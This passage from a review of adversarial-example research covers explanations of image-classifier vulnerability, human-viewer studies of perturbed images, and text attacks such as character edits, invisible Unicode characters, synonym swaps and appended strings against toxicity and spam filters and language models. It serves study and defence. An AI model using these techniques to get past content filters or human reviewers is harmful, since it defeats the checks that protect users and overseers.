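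They also used an adversarially trained (robust) network to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated photograph until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values as it did for the original. They gave this rebuilt picture the original's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores now comes from the unrelated photograph and should no longer predict that label. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each rebuilt set and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures.

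| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

This is some of the best causal evidence in the field, because Ilyas and colleagues changed only the data, kept ordinary training, and got a partly robust network. The control shows that rebuilding the data does not produce this robustness by itself. But the network's robust accuracy of 21.85% is far below the 70.90% from adversarial training, so removing the features that the robust network ignores did not reproduce the full effect of adversarial training.

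The table also shows that adversarial training nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered pictures, from 4.75% to 9.17%. The feature explanation predicts an increase of this kind, since a network that stops using useful patterns has less information to go on. These figures are for networks from 2019, and the increase varies with the network, the data and the budget.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended networks by running AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks. Its standard CIFAR-10 test uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, which often leaves no visible change in the picture. The scores are upper limits on accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack might find errors that AutoAttack misses. Salvatore and colleagues report a score of 71.07% for one network published in 2023, meaning it fails on nearly three pictures in ten. The best score in late 2026 should be at least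 that high. Leading entries use adversarial training with extra pictures from image generators, or add a penalty when the network's answers to the original and altered pictures differ.

Salvatore and colleagues did not give people the same test. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange because AutoAttack needs a gradient, which nobody can calculate for a brain. Showing people images designed to fool a network would be closer to a transfer attack.

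### Features that help only one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the hidden patterns should be called useful, because they think a useful feature should help under many kinds of training, as ears and fur do. They rebuilt pictures with robust and ordinary networks, following Ilyas and colleagues, and then trained new networks on them by three methods that do not need labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar internal values to altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal values and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method reached when trained on natural photographs.

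On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training with labels kept 65% of the natural accuracy when the pictures had only non-robust features, while diffusion training kept 14%. With robust features, they kept 88% and 86% respectively. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 43% of its accuracy with non-robust features and 79% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

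This narrows the feature explanation but doesn't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues made their claim about networks trained with labels, and Li and colleagues confirm that the patterns help such networks. The rebuilt pictures also contain only the patterns that a network trained with labels had used, so this test would miss any other faint patterns that a diffusion model might rely on.

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, under an L∞ budget, to attack networks trained on the robust pictures. These networks were much less robust than the earlier results suggested, even when trained with ordinary labels. Ilyas and colleagues had measured robustness under L2, so the difference may come partly from the change of measure and partly from the stronger attack.

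### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, investigate whether adversarial examples arise from the way networks store features. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if they overlap slightly. Storing more features than units in this way is called superposition. It works well when each input contains only a few of the features, because interference from the overlaps then seldom adds up, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses small amounts of it.

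An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising one of those by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target, which the threshold would filter out, but raising all 100 adds 0.5. This is the linear argument applied to stored features instead of pixels. The attack nudges many unrelated features, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. The same thing can happen at the next layer.

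Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Each model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Toy models are useful because the experimenter knows what all the features are. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and its length is about 1 if the model has learned the feature and about 0 if it has not. The number of learned features per hidden unit therefore measures superposition, and any value above 1 means features must overlap.

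Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often features occur in the training data. They trained 30 models, with the share of features present ranging from 100% down to 10%. Models trained on sparser data stored more features per unit and were easier to attack, meaning that a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input damaged their reconstructions more. The one exception to the trend was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

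Sparser data changes the inputs as well as the model, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they found, because an attacker has fewer active units to manipulate when fewer features are present. The reverse experiment partly avoids this problem by keeping the sparsity the same and changing the training. Adversarially trained models stored fewer features per unit than ordinary ones, and in the pair Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the average overlap in the ordinary model was twice that in the robust one.

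In the toy models, changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. Some of the adversarially trained models were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the features overlap matters as well as how much. The toy models reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so an attack makes the reconstruction worse. Applying the result to classifiers that give wrong labels with high confidence requires a further assumption.

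The experiments on full-size networks varied robustness and looked for an effect on superposition, but did not test the reverse. Nobody knows the true list of features in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so Gorton and Lewis could neither set its superposition nor measure it directly. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that try to reconstruct a layer's values from a few entries in a long list of learned features. More overlap between features should make reconstruction harder. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions adversarially trained under L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoder could use the same number of features, it reconstructed the layer values of the more robust networks more accurately.

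Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error. But a robust network may discard fine detail, so that its internal values vary in fewer directions and are easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap. In that case, the experiment would show only that adversarial training simplifies a network.

They also counted how many autoencoder features each picture activates. In the last stage of the ResNet18, unaltered pictures activated 126 features on average, and pictures altered by PGD activated 351. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised the average only to 128. The PGD result is what we would expect from superposition if a strong attack works by slightly changing many features. A comparison with random noise of the same size would make this evidence more convincing, because any unusual input might activate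 extra features.

### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore and colleagues study what they call a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. Most of these inputs look nothing like photographs. The researchers' idea is that if the manifold for "cat" fills nearly all of the image space, a photograph of a dog has to be close to it.

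To sample the region for each class, they started with a picture of random noise, moved every value a little in the direction that raised the probability of the class, and reset any value that left the range from 0 to 1. They repeated the last two steps until the probability passed 0.9 and kept the result. They collected up to a million samples this way and measured their dimension by two methods.

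The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions of spread, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because almost all the variance lies along one of them.

The other method estimates the dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances are almost equal in high dimensions. The median ratio of the larger to the smaller is 2^(1/d) in d dimensions, which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500. The method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

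For an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and zero robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 and the neighbour method gave at least 500, compared with about 10 and 20 for natural photographs of one class. For an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar results. The region for a caption of random letters was just as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

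Any region of this kind has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio describes the spread of the samples, which began as noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for ordinary networks. The search evidently had to move the noise so little that its spread barely changed. This means that almost any noise picture is very close to one that the network confidently classifies as "cat", but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the region near photographs.

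### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues worked out the distance from a random picture to a region with a simple shape. They took an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from comparing two random values between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds that amount, because there is no way to move along the ellipsoid to close the gap. In the dimensions that it does have, the random picture is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts.

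With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509 from a random picture, nearly as far as another random picture. At 3,060 dimensions, the first term of the squared distance shrinks to 2. In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d equaled the full number of dimensions.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas Ilyas and colleagues reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero with perturbations of at most 0.5. Real class regions are far closer to photographs than these ellipsoids are to random pictures, so something other than dimension must explain most of the closeness.

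### Correlation and cause across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have class regions of lower dimension, and that those regions would be farther from random pictures. Both predictions held, and a smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural photographs.

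For most networks and classes, the samples look like noise to a person. A few look like animals, but only for the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks. In the network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000 and produced no recognisable samples.

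The correlation does not show that large regions cause adversarial examples. None of the networks had been trained specifically to have smaller regions. Most had undergone some form of adversarial training, which also changes the features they use and may reduce superposition, according to Gorton and Lewis's evidence. Either change could produce the extra robustness, with the smaller regions as a side effect.

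The measurement could also produce part of the correlation. If small perturbations easily change a network's answer, the search stops after a short move and the samples still look like noise, which has a very high dimension. If larger perturbations are needed, the search moves farther and the samples develop shared structure, which lowers the measured dimension. Dimension and robust accuracy would then both reflect how easily perturbations change the network's answer. Salvatore and colleagues found that searches starting from photographs give distances closely related to those starting from noise, which makes the measure more relevant to real attacks but does not separate cause from effect.

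The comparison between robust and ordinary networks also partly reflects how confident they are. On photographs they classify correctly, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes most real pictures of the class. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident, so the same threshold keeps most of these pictures.

Low confidence away from the training data is not enough to make a network robust, as the radial basis function network's low-confidence errors showed. A network with only small regions of high confidence could still be easy to fool if the attacker just needs a wrong label, at any confidence.

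### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The three explanations are largely compatible. Faint patterns in the data could be among the features that a network stores in superposition. Gorton and Lewis propose that this is why networks learn from mislabelled pictures, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A network that responds to many faint patterns will also need only a small change to its input to become confident, which would give it large class regions. Nakkiran's examples could be cases in which the interference depends on how one network arranged its features, although nobody has tested this.

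Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features alone would not explain why robust networks have smaller regions in so many directions at once. This objection is not decisive, because a network that ignored many faint patterns might well behave this way.

A network with enough room to store every feature separately should still be vulnerable if faint patterns in the data are the main cause, but robust if superposition is, even when the data contain faint patterns. An experimenter could test this by making two sets of artificial pictures whose features are all known, one set with a faint predictive pattern and one without, and training networks with and without enough room on each set. Nakkiran's black and white pictures are a partial test. They have one visible feature, which a network can represent without superposition, yet the trained network was vulnerable. Superposition could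 explain that result only if the memorised pictures also count as features.

The class-region explanation could be tested directly by training networks to have smaller class regions, without showing them any adversarial examples, and then measuring robust accuracy. The penalty used to shrink the regions could not rely on pictures made by following the network's gradient, because that would amount to adversarial training on noise. An easier test would compare classes within a single network. Salvatore and colleagues found that the dimension of these regions varies greatly between classes. If dimension itself affects robustness, attackers should find it easier to push photographs into the classes with larger regions. All the classes in one network share the same training method, so this test would avoid the main confounding factor in the comparison of 18 networks.

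## Experiments with human viewers of altered images

A person checking a model's answers will usually miss a small adversarial perturbation. Experiments have tested whether viewers can tell an altered picture from an untouched one, and whether the alteration changes what they think the picture shows. The two results can differ, since a viewer may notice noise on a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat.

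### Why reviewers miss perturbations

Many perturbations are close to the limit of what people can see. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) suggest that people miss changes like those in the panda picture because their eyes have limited acuity and contrast sensitivity, which may have little to do with how the brain recognises objects. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that vision is sharp only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field. On a screen 61 centimetres away, that is a spot about 5 centimetres wide. Viewers cannot see fine detail elsewhere until they look straight at it.

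The changes also spread across the whole picture, so no single spot stands out, and they leave shapes intact. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) compared altered versions of a panda photograph and showed that small perturbations left the outlines found by an edge-detection program almost intact. People rely heavily on shape to recognise objects, while networks seem to rely more on texture.

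A reviewer normally has no original to compare with the altered picture, so faint noise that would be obvious when switching between the two can pass for camera noise or compression artifacts.

### Why a budget is only a rough guide to visibility

Suppose someone adds the same faint checkerboard to a photograph of a clear sky and a photograph of gravel. Its squares are eight pixels wide and alternately lighten and darken the image by four brightness steps. The pattern is fairly easy to see in the sky, where neighbouring parts are almost equally bright, but it is hidden in the gravel, where they already differ by dozens of steps. Vision scientists call this masking. Both perturbations have the same L∞ size, 4/255, and the same L2 size.

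For other kinds of change, numerical size is an even poorer guide to visibility. A slight rotation can greatly change many pixel values but is barely noticeable. Removing a few important edges can alter what a person sees, even though the numerical change is small.

Some researchers call a perturbation invisible if its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is high enough, but they use different cutoffs. For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR in decibels is −20 log₁₀(r), where r is the root mean square of the changes. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* uses a cutoff of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.6 brightness steps on a 0–255 scale. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* uses 30 decibels, or about 8 steps.

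An experiment in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) casts doubt on the lower cutoff. In it, 330 people recruited online each looked at 50 bird pictures and said which had been perturbed. Each set contained ten photographs in five versions, the original and one for each of four perturbation budgets. The table compares their answers with the accuracy of an undefended ResNet50, which classified 73.7% of unaltered bird pictures correctly. The PSNR values are calculated as if every pixel value changed by the full budget.

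| Budget | PSNR | Viewers | Accuracy of the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48 dB | Almost always missed the change | 0.15% |
| 2/255 | 42 dB | Mostly missed it | 0.00% |
| 4/255 | 36 dB | Noticed it more than half the time | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 30 dB | Noticed it over 80% of the time | 0.00% |

Viewers flagged most of the pictures perturbed by eight steps, even though a perturbation of that size just passes the 30-decibel test. The network failed almost completely at one step, so an attacker facing an undefended model does not need to risk a visible change.

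Other attacks are harder to see at the same budget or a larger one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that process both images and text. Viewers knew they were looking for perturbations, and half of their 50 images had one. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

In a second test from the same work, ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The experimenters told them that half the images were perturbed, though all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. Viewers picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of the two least visible. Since everyone had to pick 20, these percentages are useful for comparing the attacks' visibility but don't measure how often people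 would notice them unprompted.

Researchers have looked for a measure that fits human judgment better than L2 and similar measures do. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected viewers' ratings of altered images to test fifteen alternatives. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that L2 and similar measures do not fit human perception, and neither do several alternatives, including a distance based on a neural network's internal values.

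*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported better results for LPIPS, another distance of that kind. Across seven types of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people spotted the changes. Part of the disagreement may arise because a measure can rank attacks well on average and still misjudge individual pictures.

### Whether perturbations change what people see

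Elsayed and colleagues tried to fool people with perturbations designed to fool ten neural networks. They added a layer to the networks that blurred the picture towards its borders, as the eye does, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 32/255 of its range, which is a large amount. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted visual processing, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

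To check whether the perturbations caused errors simply by making pictures less clear, the experimenters included a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its strength but broke its match with the picture. Most people did worse with the perturbation the right way up: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither label was correct. For example, participants might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks. They chose the label the perturbation was designed to produce more often than chance.

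Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment with the same group sizes and exposure times, probably using the same data. They report that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. By comparison, the attack reduced accuracy to zero in the networks used to design it and fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time.

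They also point out that such a large perturbation could hide important details in the original picture, even though the same perturbation turned upside down does not. With no time limit, people still misidentified 13.5% of the altered images of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the control images.

To avoid this problem, Veerabadran and colleagues ran further experiments with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and unlimited viewing time. In one, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, such as a picture of an omelette. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

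At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the version the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. If all other choices were random, the perturbation would have determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. The effect on people is statistically reliable but tiny. When people classified single pictures instead, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

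The effect on people depends strongly on the network that guides the attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, but with perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbations were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

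These perturbations had an L2 size of 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. They often added recognisable features of another animal. If people see a different animal in the altered picture, it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. But the experiment shows that some changes of this size alter what people see, and that adversarial training brings a network's sensitivities closer to those of humans.

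The match between adversarially trained networks and human viewers is still far from complete. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of such networks disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels. Each network matched individual human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while other people's majority answer matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

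The networks did poorly partly because of the experiment's design. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each human choice, and their average agreement with people had to be about 50%. Seventeen other networks, which had no role in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were generated, not photographs with small perturbations, so the experiment compares how people and networks classify unusual images and provides little evidence about whether people notice an attack.

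### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could work out what a network had mistaken an image for. Their eight experiments had 1,800 participants before exclusions. In the first, people saw patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a "bagel", and chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another experiment used handwritten digits with some pixels altered, and 89% of participants guessed the network's wrong answer more often than chance.

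Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that the share of people who beat chance overstates the agreement between people and the network, because someone can beat chance by a very small margin. The average participant matched the network on only 16% of the altered digits, compared with 11% expected by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether the choice of wrong labels affects the results. They showed people ten of the patterns, with four labels to choose from for each. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were chosen at random. When the wrong labels named objects with similar colours or shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People seem to have ruled out unlikely labels without recognising the network's answer in the image.

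### Visible changes that people ignore

Some attacks work even though anyone can see the change. In a well-known example, a colourful sticker makes networks label a banana "toaster". A person sees the sticker beside the banana but disregards it, while the classifier has to assign one label to the whole picture. Marks on road signs can work the same way, as can odd wording that does not change a text's meaning.

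Viewers can sometimes guess which label a patch will produce. Zhou and Firestone showed people photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, covering about 2% of the pixels. According to Dujmović and colleagues' reanalysis, people picked the network's wrong label over a random one 73.5% of the time. The patches sometimes looked like miniature versions of the object named by that wrong label.

Attackers can also make patches hard to see by designing them to blend into the picture, as *IAP* (2025) describes. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning each saw pairs of images, one altered and one clean. They correctly identified 94.5% of the images with an ordinary patch but only 4.2% of those with a blended patch. The first figure shows that people notice ordinary patches when asked to look for tampering, but the test did not measure whether they would report one if their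 job were to name the object.

Large changes to an image's colour or texture can still look natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a test in which 598 online workers saw an original and an altered image together for three seconds and chose the realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time after a colour change and 43.3% after a texture change, compared with about 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

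In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test. They asked 346 people to rate how modified images looked, and counted an attack as imperceptible only if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. Three attacks that change colours and three that use image generators all failed this test. Passing for natural in a quick comparison is therefore weak evidence that a change is invisible.

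### From the laboratory to a review queue

Forced-choice tasks are good at revealing weak influences because participants must answer even when they see no reason to prefer either option. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to what a reviewer would report. Someone checking logged images can call a picture normal and doesn't have to choose which of two pictures looks more like a cat.

The visibility tests also differ from routine review. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants examples of perturbed images beforehand, and four in five of the test images were perturbed. Participants also saw five versions of each photograph, which may have helped them learn what the original looked like. The researchers conclude that untrained operators could identify the cause of most model failures at 8/255, but they did not test operators who had no reason to suspect an attack.

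Altered images are probably rare in a real review queue, so false alarms matter more there than in an experiment. Suppose one logged image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a reviewer flags 80% of the adversarial images and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 images, the reviewer would flag 8 adversarial ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged image in 600 would be adversarial.

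A reviewer who sees the model's label beside the image has a much easier task, because a cat labelled "guacamole" is obviously wrong even if the perturbation is invisible. But the reviewer may mistake the attack for an ordinary error. If the log also contains earlier versions of the image, the reviewer may find the change by comparing them.

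## Experiments with altered text

Thousands of changes to a photograph can be too faint to see, but a careful reader may notice even the smallest edit to a text, because it must replace, add or remove a whole character.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "this was a good movie". Replacing the single word "good" with "bad" reverses the opinion, so a classifier should change its answer. Misspelling every long word in a review would change far more characters but leave the opinion intact.

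Limiting the size of a change roughly preserves the meaning of an image, but not of a text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, propose four requirements for an altered text. It should keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original and give readers no reason to suspect tampering. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters the meaning, while changing "Shall I compare thee" to "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious. Not every attack has to meet all four requirements. People who download a pirated document may not mind that someone has altered it, but a phishing message fails if its recipient finds it odd.

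### Tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than directly as letters. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and computes with those lists. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several.

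Computers store text as a sequence of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. A Latin "e" and a Cyrillic "е" look the same on screen but have different code points. Some code points, such as the zero-width space, display nothing. The table shows how a hypothetical tokenizer might split part of a spam message.

| Edit | What a reader sees | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | free prize | free / prize |
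| Two letters swapped | fere prize | fer / e / prize |
| First "e" replaced with a Cyrillic one | free prize | fr / Cyrillic e / e / prize |
| Invisible character after "fr" | free prize | fr / invisible character / ee / prize |

In the last row, an invisible edit replaces one familiar token with three others and shifts every later token by two places. A spam filter that learned to respond to the token "free" no longer receives it.

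In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues explain that many systems replace a character missing from their vocabulary with a placeholder for unknown text. In other systems, the character appeared in training, but so rarely that its embedding is of little use. When they typed "paypal" with Cyrillic a's into Google Translate, it returned the Russian word for "father".

### Changing characters

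Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news items one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1, and the gradient gives an estimate of how much this increases the model's error J:

change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

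A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 90 allows 17,800 single-character replacements, and an attack can rank them all by estimated effect with one gradient calculation. The estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a character is a larger change. The attack therefore keeps several promising candidates and tests them on the model.

Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one news item switched the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. Most items needed more than one edit. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier mislabel more than nine in ten items with at least 90% confidence. When any wrong label with 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a text of 200.

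Single letters may matter so much because changing one can move a word close to an unrelated word in the classifier's internal representation. After the attack changed "local" to "loral", the nearest word was "moral", and "past" with an exclamation mark inside it was nearest to "pasturing". People use the rest of the sentence to correct such errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers classify 600 news items, half of them altered, and the workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items.

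Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. It also reduced the error rate on unaltered news from 8.27% to 7.65%, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiments it had nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered images.

*HotFlip*'s misspellings are visible, but *Bad Characters* uses edits that leave the text on screen the same or nearly so. It tests look-alike letters, invisible characters, control characters that change the order in which stored text is displayed, and extra letters followed by a backspace. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already found that look-alikes sharply reduced the performance of several language systems while affecting people only mildly or not at all.

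Boucher and colleagues allowed up to five edits per text and searched for the best places to put them. Backspace edits lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. On 250 toxic sentences, three of the four kinds of edit cut the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters did not affect it or two other models, probably because their tokenizers discard them. A service can also remove or replace unusual characters before the text reaches the model.

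Another test measured how often an attacker could obtain a chosen answer from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attacks succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases when the attacker could see the model's probabilities and 79.6% when only the label was visible. In both settings, about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any edit, because the model has three possible answers and the experimenters targeted each in turn.

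An invisible edit helps an attacker only if it reaches the model intact. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered text messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived and displayed correctly on both, but the sending app corrupted the characters that reorder text. They tried only ten messages of each kind per phone and delivery method, so the results show that an edit can survive delivery but not that it always will.

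### Swapping words

Word-level attacks avoid odd spellings by substituting real words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the target model's scores. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the correct label's score falls, then tries synonyms for the most influential words.

Suppose a classifier gives "A slow but charming film" an 80% probability of being positive. Removing "charming" lowers the probability to 55%, and removing any other word changes it less. The attack therefore tries replacements for "charming". The probability is 84% with "delightful", 62% with "pleasant" and 41% with "quaint", so the classifier labels the "quaint" version negative. A reader would probably still call that review mildly positive, though "quaint" is fainter praise than "charming".

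TextFooler looks for synonyms among the 50 words whose embeddings are nearest to the original word's. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and rejects any that change the sentence too much by an automatic measure of similarity. Jin and colleagues tested it on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained further for each task. The table gives the results from the version of their paper published in 2020.

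| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to about three words in a one-sentence review but roughly a hundred in a news article. The attack averaged between 166 and 4,403 queries per text, which could appear in a log as a run of near-duplicates.

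The choice of words to replace matters more than the number. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the one-sentence reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The random replacements still lowered its accuracy by nearly 18 points, so synonyms do more harm to a text model than faint noise does to an image model.

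Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifier label genuine articles as fake. Making fake articles pass as genuine, which is what someone spreading fake news would want, was much harder. An accuracy figure that combines both attacks makes the classifier look weaker against the second than it is.

### Adding strings

An attacker can also add text to the original without changing the original words. For example, they might add "lantern plov ((vintage" to the end of the restaurant review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude". A person would still see a complaint, with some junk at the end. This string is invented and would probably have no effect, but an attacker can use the model's gradient or its answers to search for one that does.

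Spammers have long added words typical of legitimate mail to get past filters. If "free" and "prize" together contribute four points towards spam in a linear filter and five added words subtract one point each, the total falls below zero and the message gets through. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but every added token still enters the calculation. If a language model writes its answer as text, an added string can make it give the wrong label or do something other than label the message. Such strings are often so unlike ordinary language that a filter can flag them as improbable.

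According to *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Jia and Liang (2017) fooled reading-comprehension models by inserting grammatical but irrelevant passages into stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that human readers lost little accuracy on the same task. A readable instruction to the model, such as a request to approve the message, differs because a person who sees it will understand what the sender wants.

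### What readers make of altered text

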